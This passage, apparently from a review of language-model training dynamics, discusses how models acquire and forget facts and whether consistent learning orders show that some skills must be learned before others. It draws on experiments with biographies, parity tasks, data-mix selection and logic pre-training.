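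When the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model gained more from each exposure but also forgot faster. The estimated threshold, counted in tokens of training text, became dozens of times shorter, so a fact would have to recur much more often for the model to keep it.

### The plateau before facts appear

A model trained from scratch may be unable to learn facts about individuals at first. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on the same people with new sentence patterns, so memorized wording would not help.

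The learning curves had three phases:

1. The model quickly learns how common each attribute value is. If 200 birthplaces are equally common, its surprisal on the birthplace falls to log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits.
2. The loss stays at that level. The model knows what birthplaces look like but not who was born where.
3. The loss falls again as the model links people to their attributes.

The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appears half as often, so training takes about twice as long to cover the same number of biographies per person.

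Zucchet and colleagues found that the network builds a recall circuit during the plateau. Early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token, MLP layers retrieve stored facts about that person, and a later attention layer picks out the attribute that completes the sentence. Without this last connection, an error in predicting "Shanghai" produces little useful correction at the person's name, so the model learns the association very slowly.

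They tested this by training new models with attention patterns copied from a reference model. Patterns from late in the plateau sped up learning, and patterns from after the plateau removed it. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than untrained ones, because at that stage the reference model mostly attended to the kind of attribute and not to the name. Because the experiment changed the attention patterns directly, it gives causal evidence, beyond the match in timing, that they affect the plateau.

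The plateau is also shorter when a few people appear much more often than others in the training data, but the model then learns facts about the rarer people more slowly. Training on a subset of the people first and adding the rest later gave both a short plateau and faster learning afterwards.

OLMo showed no such plateau on the invented facts, probably because even the earliest checkpoint had been trained on 170 billion tokens and already had circuits for recalling facts. If so, the plateau comes from first learning how to store facts, which a model does before it learns most facts.

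### How new facts damage old ones

Zucchet and colleagues then trained the finished models on new people only. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Attention patterns stayed stable, so the recall circuit was probably intact. A network with a single hidden layer and no attention behaved similarly on a simple association task, which suggests the damage occurs in the MLP layers, where new associations overwrite old ones. Mixing biographies of the original people into the new training data reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

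As the models learned the correct attributes for names in the training data, they also began to confidently predict specific, wrong attributes for names that were not in it. Training on new people must first undo these errors, and the models' recall of the old facts gets worse in the meantime.

Specific newer facts may interfere with a model's recall of older ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on one fact after another. For facts on which a model now failed every question, 225 of 327 wrong answers (68.8%) contained material from a later fact. The study suggests that the model may have lost access to the old facts without general damage. Models trained on varied examples answered 77.4% of questions correctly when the prompt supplied the relevant fact, so they could still use a fact, but this doesn't show that the original was still in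 the weights.

Ordinary pre-training shuffles its text, so old facts keep reappearing and sudden forgetting of this kind should be rarer. Slower forgetting could still go unnoticed, because the average loss can keep falling while predictions get worse on the few tokens that depend on particular facts.

In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on about 13 billion tokens from one general text collection and then on 49 billion from another. Perplexity on the first collection kept improving during the second stage. They also tested the model on names that were more common in the first collection than in the second, checking whether it could produce a name from the 32 tokens before it and whether it could continue the text after the name. But both of these scores dropped markedly at the switch and recovered slowly.

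Perplexity clearly did not capture everything that changed, but the drop may not mean that the model lost facts. The names were rarer in the second collection, so a model that adapted to it would correctly give them less probability, as with "lane". Liao and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on selected passages and then resumed training on text from the same source as before. The scores still fell, but the model may have been losing wording it had memorized from the repeated passages. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask about the same facts in new words, as in the biography study.

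They also tried to prevent forgetting by returning to earlier passages during training. The share of names the model produced rose from 5.3 to 5.5 per thousand. On a test of about 200,000 passages, that is about 45 more names, a difference that could be due to chance. Training directly on the test passages raised the share to 14.5 per thousand, so the model could have recalled far more.

A more direct method is to ask the same factual questions before and after further training. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) counts answers that change from wrong to right as acquisition and those that change from right to wrong as forgetting. The overall score reflects only the difference between the two, so a model that gains 12 answers out of 100 and loses 9 improves by just 3 points. Repeating the count for every pair of neighbouring checkpoints in a run would show how much a model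 forgets while its overall score is still rising.

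## Does a stable order show that some things must be learned before others?

A stable order does not by itself show that one skill depends on another, because unrelated skills will also appear in a fixed order if some are rarer or harder than others. Experiments that change the training data show that practising one skill can speed up learning another, but they rarely show that a model couldn't have learned the second skill without the first.

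Skill B strictly depends on skill A if a model can't learn B until it has learned A, and merely benefits from A if learning A makes B quicker to learn. Models usually learn composite tasks no earlier than their parts, which could be because the composites strictly depend on the parts, benefit from them, or are simply harder.

### The argument from sudden changes

Chang and colleagues argue for dependence from the sudden falls and rises in their single-token curves. Their argument has four steps:

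1. The training text is in random order, so the mix of text is the same throughout the run.
2. Many sudden changes in a token's surprisal recur in runs with different starting weights and different orders of the text. Neither a lucky start nor a particular batch can explain them.
3. Something must differ between the start of training and the moment just before the change. Otherwise the change could have happened at the start.
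4. The main remaining difference is in the model itself, so the change depends on what the model has already learned.

They cautiously conclude that some abilities can appear only after others, "or at least only once the model reaches some particular state". They also allow that the relevant difference may lie partly in the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights.

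The last step of the argument is the weakest, because the earlier learning may be partial progress on the same skill. Suppose a network needs to see a pattern 1,000 times before its predictions visibly improve, and the pattern appears once every 50 steps. The loss on that pattern will drop at about step 50,000 in every run, even if the pattern is unrelated to anything else the network learns.

Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 tasks, in each of which it had to tell whether a different pair of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. They made some tasks much more common than others. No task required the answer to another, yet the loss on each dropped sharply at its own time, and the network generally learned the more common tasks first (the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80). With other seeds, or with the frequencies assigned to different tasks,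 the correlation ranged from −0.63 to −0.77. Some pairs shared a bit, so the tasks were not completely unrelated, but frequency was enough to produce most of the order.

### How closely do runs agree?

The second step of the argument needs evidence that the changes recur. Chang and colleagues found that a token's curve in one run is typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. Among a million tokens, about 700 other tokens' curves would still be closer. The measure reflects each curve's height as well as its timing, so the curves of a common word and a rare name would be far apart even if both fell gradually. Counting how many sudden changes recur within a narrow range of steps would test the premise more directly.

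The models' predictions also agreed closely at each checkpoint. After step 1,000, the surprisals from any two runs correlated at more than 0.95. Agreement was highest when the models were predicting from word frequency, reached a low point as they approached 5-gram predictions, and then rose for the rest of training. The main exception came at around step 500,000, when one model's loss briefly rose.

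Answers to test questions agree less well. van der Wal and colleagues compared the Pythia runs on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance and actually agree on 62.5%, κ is 0.5. In the Pythia runs, κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. The researchers suspect that all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. Later in training, runs with similar overall accuracy gave different answers to many questions.

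The broad course of training was more regular. van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their size and spread, and sorted the checkpoints into five states with a hidden Markov model. Nearly all runs passed through the states in the same order and at similar times. For example, the ten runs with 31 million weights made their second transition at step 42,000 on average, with a standard deviation of only 2,600 steps.

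The exceptions were the two runs with 410 million weights whose loss spiked. They left the usual sequence long before their test scores suffered, entering the third state early and then missing the next transition. When their accuracy later dropped sharply, they went back to an earlier state. But the states were of little use as an early warning, because predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

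These two runs show that later training can go differently when the weights take an unusual path, even with the same learning-rate schedule and text source. They don't show that one skill depends on another, because the states summarize the weights, not what the model can do.

### What else changes during training?

The learning rate follows the same schedule in every run, so it could produce changes that recur across seeds. In the Pythia runs, the parts of the network's internal activity that carry linguistic information changed fastest around step 2,000, roughly when warmup ended, and then more slowly as the learning rate fell.

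The learning-rate schedule is unlikely to explain everything, since Belrose and colleagues found much the same n-gram phases with a longer warmup. But no one has tracked most of the sudden changes in single tokens under a second schedule.

The optimizer's state also changes, because Adam keeps a record of recent gradients and uses it along with the current batch to compute each update. Clearing this record partway through a run would show whether any of the sudden changes depend on it.

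Repetition is another possible cause of late changes in the experiment by Chang and colleagues. Their models finished the first pass through the training text after about 156,000 steps and saw only repeated text from then on, although the mix of text stayed constant. A change at step 300,000 could therefore be related to memorization, but a change at step 50,000 could not be due to a second pass. The Pythia runs avoid this problem because they go through their text only about once.

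### Grammar that improves in parallel

Models can acquire skills in a consistent order even when no skill has to be learned before another. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, distinguish sequential learning, in which a complex skill starts to improve only after the model has mastered simpler ones, from parallel learning, in which all skills start improving together but at different speeds.

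Suppose accuracy on skill A rises by 10 percentage points every 1,000 steps and accuracy on skill B by 2 points. If a skill counts as learned once its accuracy has risen by 20 points, the model learns A at step 2,000 and B at step 10,000. The order will be the same in every run, even though B improves from the start.

Evanson and colleagues trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds on Wikipedia text and evaluated them every 100 steps on 96 tests, mostly of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. All the models ended above chance on 64 of the tests. The researchers ranked these 64 by how early each model reached 90% of its final accuracy on them, and the models' rankings correlated at 0.74 on average. Yet 95% of the tests were already improving within the first 300 steps, which supports the view that the models learned these skills in parallel.

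A model can improve on a test of subject-verb agreement without learning the grammatical rule, because the verb often matches the nearest noun as well as its subject. When the subject and the nearest noun differed in number, the models never got above chance on the most complex sentences. They also went through an early stage of preferring plural verbs, which raised their scores on plural sentences and lowered them on singular ones. Accuracy could therefore start rising because of a shortcut, while the rule came later and depended on something else.

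Any grammatical abilities that require others may be among those that the small models never acquired. These models had only 181 megabytes of training text and failed some of the tests. A larger GPT-2 model trained on 40 gigabytes scored above chance on 93 of the 96 tests.

Evanson and colleagues could not tell whether the late abilities appeared late because the constructions are rare or because they are complex. Chang and colleagues accept that many grammatical abilities develop in parallel, but suggest that some other abilities, or finer parts of grammar, may depend on one another.

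### Demand divided by difficulty

Minniti and colleagues offer a theory that includes rarity, difficulty and the effect of earlier learning. They treat skills as quanta and ask how long gradient descent takes to build each one. Each step moves the weights towards the skill by approximately

progress per step ≈ η · p · s

where η is the learning rate, p is the share of examples that need the skill (its demand), and s is how strongly each of those examples pushes the weights in the right direction. If the weights have to move a distance d before the skill works reliably, then

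time ≈ d / (η · p · s)

The theory combines d and s into a single measure of difficulty, the conditional complexity κ = d/s. (This κ is unrelated to Cohen's kappa.) At a fixed learning rate, the time is proportional to κ/p, and the skill with the highest priority comes next:

priority = p / κ

The complexity is conditional, meaning it depends on what the network can already do. Calculating x⁸ is hard to learn directly, but its complexity is lower for a network that has learned to square numbers, because that network only has to square three times.

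The table compares a common but hard skill with a rarer, easier one. A third skill, C, makes the hard one easier to learn. Times are in arbitrary units.

| | Demand p | κ without C | Time without C | κ with C | Time with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, hard skill | 10% | 50 | 500 | 20 | 200 |
| Rarer, easy skill | 4% | 10 | 250 | 10 | 250 |

Without C, the model learns the easy, rarer skill first, but if it already has C, it learns the hard, more common skill first. A change in the data could also reverse the order. If demand for the hard skill rose from 10% to 25%, its learning time without C would be 50/0.25 = 200, again shorter than the easy skill's. Someone who saw only the new order couldn't tell whether the model had reused C or had more practice at the hard skill.

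The theory also allows strict prerequisites, which a model must have before it can start learning a skill. But for natural text, no one knows the conditional complexities in advance, so the theory can't yet predict an order. Minniti and colleagues estimated complexity in their number-naming model by counting the groups of weights involved in learning each quantum. Later quanta tended to be rarer and have lower priority, as expected, but the complexity estimate doesn't directly measure how much the earlier quanta helped.

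### An order that reverses when the data change

In a more controlled experiment, Minniti and colleagues paired parent tasks with child tasks. The answer to a parent task is 1 if exactly one of two particular bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. A child task applies the same rule to another pair of bits, then combines the result with the parent's answer using NAND, which gives 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. For example, if the parent's bits are 1 and 0, its answer is 1. If the child's own bits are 1 and 1, they give 0, so the child's answer is NAND(1, 0) = 1.

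The network received the bits, a task label and the correct final answer, but no information about which tasks were related. It could learn a child task by building on the parent, or directly as a rule about all the bits involved. The researchers varied how often child tasks appeared in the training data relative to parent tasks, and counted how many of 96 child tasks the networks learned before their parents, over three seeds.

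| Questions about a child for each question about its parent | Children learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

Parents always came first at a ratio of 1.1, but about three-quarters of the children came first at a ratio of 5. The parents were therefore not necessary, although someone who had seen only the runs at 1.1 might have concluded that they were.

The loss curves couldn't settle the matter either. At a ratio of 1.1, a reconstruction that assumed children built on their parents fitted the loss exactly as well as one that assumed direct learning. The two differed only at a ratio of 5, where direct learning fitted better, with a median error of 0.070 bits compared with 0.136.

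In a hierarchy with more levels, frequency alone explained 91% of the variation in learning times. Each additional level increased learning time by about 14%, and including this effect raised the explained variation to 93%. Minniti and colleagues interpret this as depth slowing learning somewhat, not as evidence of strict prerequisites. Language may be different because its complex skills may be too hard to learn directly, but a stable order in language can't show that they are.

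### Training on what the model is about to learn

If B strictly depends on A, a model prevented from learning A will never learn B, however much it practises B. Few experiments test this. Şahin and colleagues came close when they removed the training signal for copying. Their model still learned other few-shot tasks, which counts against strict dependence on strong copying. The recall circuit studied by Zucchet and colleagues is a better candidate for a prerequisite, because supplying its attention patterns in advance removed the plateau that otherwise comes before the model learns facts. Other experiments change how much of each kind of text a model trains on, which makes it harder to separate the effect of dependence from that of a better data mix.

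Wang and colleagues made loss fall 11% faster by using learning times to choose the training mix. They first trained a reference model with 290 million weights and estimated when it learned each of a billion tokens. They then scored each training sample by the share of its tokens that the reference model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Finally, they resumed training at step 2,000 with more high-scoring samples and fewer low-scoring ones.

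In a second version, the researchers fitted a power law to the loss on each sample, used it throughout training to estimate how much further that loss would fall, and favoured the samples with the largest predicted drop. After an initial 1,000 steps of ordinary training, the new model reached the same losses about 1.12 times as fast as one trained on the usual mix. Both results show that learning times can help to choose a better mix of data. Neither experiment withheld a skill, so they provide little evidence about whether some skills must be learned before others.

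On the arithmetic task, from step 100,000 of a 400,000-step run, the most useful examples were those that the reference model had learned over roughly the next 25,000 steps. From later checkpoints, the most useful examples were ones it had learned later. Examples far ahead of the model's current stage helped little. When Wang and colleagues replaced the answers to some examples that the reference model never learned with random wrong ones, it made almost no difference over the next 10,000 steps.

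The model may have gained nothing from these examples because it lacked a prerequisite, or because the skill is difficult. If a skill takes 300,000 steps to learn, 10,000 steps may be too few to show progress. Another result is mild evidence against dependence. When the researchers gave wrong answers to examples that the model had learned long before, it forgot some of them and its loss rose, but the loss then fell about as quickly as in ordinary training. If new learning had relied heavily on those old skills, the loss should have fallen more slowly. But the wrong answers made up only 5% of the data, so most of the old skills may have survived.

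The order of learning was largely the same whether the training data had an even mix of short and long arithmetic expressions or mostly short ones, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two orders. Frequency can't explain why short expressions came first in the even mix, so either their lower difficulty or the help they give with longer ones must matter. Neither mix made long expressions more common than short ones, the kind of change that reversed the order for Minniti and colleagues.

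### Mixing in skills that might help

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* tests directly whether training on one skill helps a model learn another. It calls skill A a prerequisite of skill B if a model trained on an equal mix of the two needs no more data in total to learn B than a model trained on B alone. A prerequisite in this sense helps a model learn B but need not be strictly necessary for it.

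One test used chains of statements such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y". Each of the five skills was to give the value of the variable at one position in the chain, from first to fifth. A model trained equally on the first three skills learned the third in 35.9% fewer steps than a model trained only on the third. Because only a third of its training examples covered that skill, it needed about 79% fewer examples of the third skill. But the model trained only on the third skill also learned it eventually, so training on the first two helped but was not necessary.

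The skills that help a model learn another skill are not always its logical prerequisites. The fourth variable's value follows directly from the third's, but adding examples of the second skill helped with the fourth, while adding examples of the third hardly helped. In a test of three-digit addition, practice with the tens digit sped up learning of the ones digit, even though the ones digit doesn't depend on it.

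The researchers then built an algorithm, Skill-It, that gives more training to skills that are still weak and to skills that help with them. The next table compares it with other ways of dividing the same amount of training among the five chain skills. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training mix | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the fifth variable |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven shares | 62.9% | 54.4% |
| Easier skills first | 66.6% | 54.4% |
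| Harder skills first | 82.8% | 62.4% |
| Equal shares | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Skill-It | 99.4% | 99.6% |

Almost all of the improvement over uneven shares came from using equal shares, not from the algorithm. The effect of the mix is still evidence that the skills help each other. The uneven mix had proportions of 1:1:1:3:5. If these run from the first skill to the fifth, the fifth received 45% of the examples. Equal shares cut this to 20%, yet accuracy on that skill rose from near chance to 98.2%.

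Starting with the easier skills worked worse than starting with the harder ones. We would expect the opposite if the easier skills were strict prerequisites, although the schedules also spread practice over time differently than equal shares did.

The gain on ordinary text was tiny. The researchers used the method to choose proportions of web pages, code, books and other sources for a model with 3 billion weights that had already been trained on a trillion tokens. After training on 3 billion more tokens, its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 64.4%, compared with 64.3% when the sources had equal shares. Each "skill" in this experiment was just a source of text, so even a larger gain would have been little evidence about which abilities depend on which.

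### Logic before language

Another way to look for dependence is to teach a skill before ordinary pre-training begins. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, first trained a model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. For example, Q follows from "P implies Q" and "P". They then replaced only the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

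They compared it with a model that had no preliminary training and with two others that had trained on different artificial data, one by matching brackets and the other by carrying out simple procedures such as sorting. They tested the models on 17 of the simple tasks from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, including tasks on word forms and reading comprehension.

| Preliminary training | Final accuracy on the 17 tasks |
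|---|---|
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and similar procedures | 76.8% |
| Matching brackets | 80.3% |
| Formal derivations | 87.4% |

The model trained on derivations reached an average of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the model with no preliminary training. That figure is probably imprecise, because the ordinary model finished at 77.3%, so it must have fallen back below 80%. The choice of tasks may also favour preliminary training, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models with such training reached 80%. This would exclude any task that only the ordinary model learned. Each result comes from a single full run.

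If the advantage holds up in further runs, training on the derivations apparently leaves something in the weights that makes later skills easier to learn. A better mix of ordinary text can't explain the advantage, because all four models trained on the same collection of it. Nor does just any artificial data produce it, since sorting and similar procedures brought no gain.

The derivations help, but this doesn't show that they are required. The ordinary model learned most of the same skills without them, and all four models levelled off at similar scores on the grammar test BLiMP. Stronger evidence of a requirement would be a skill that models never acquire from ordinary text, however long they train, but do acquire after learning formal derivations.
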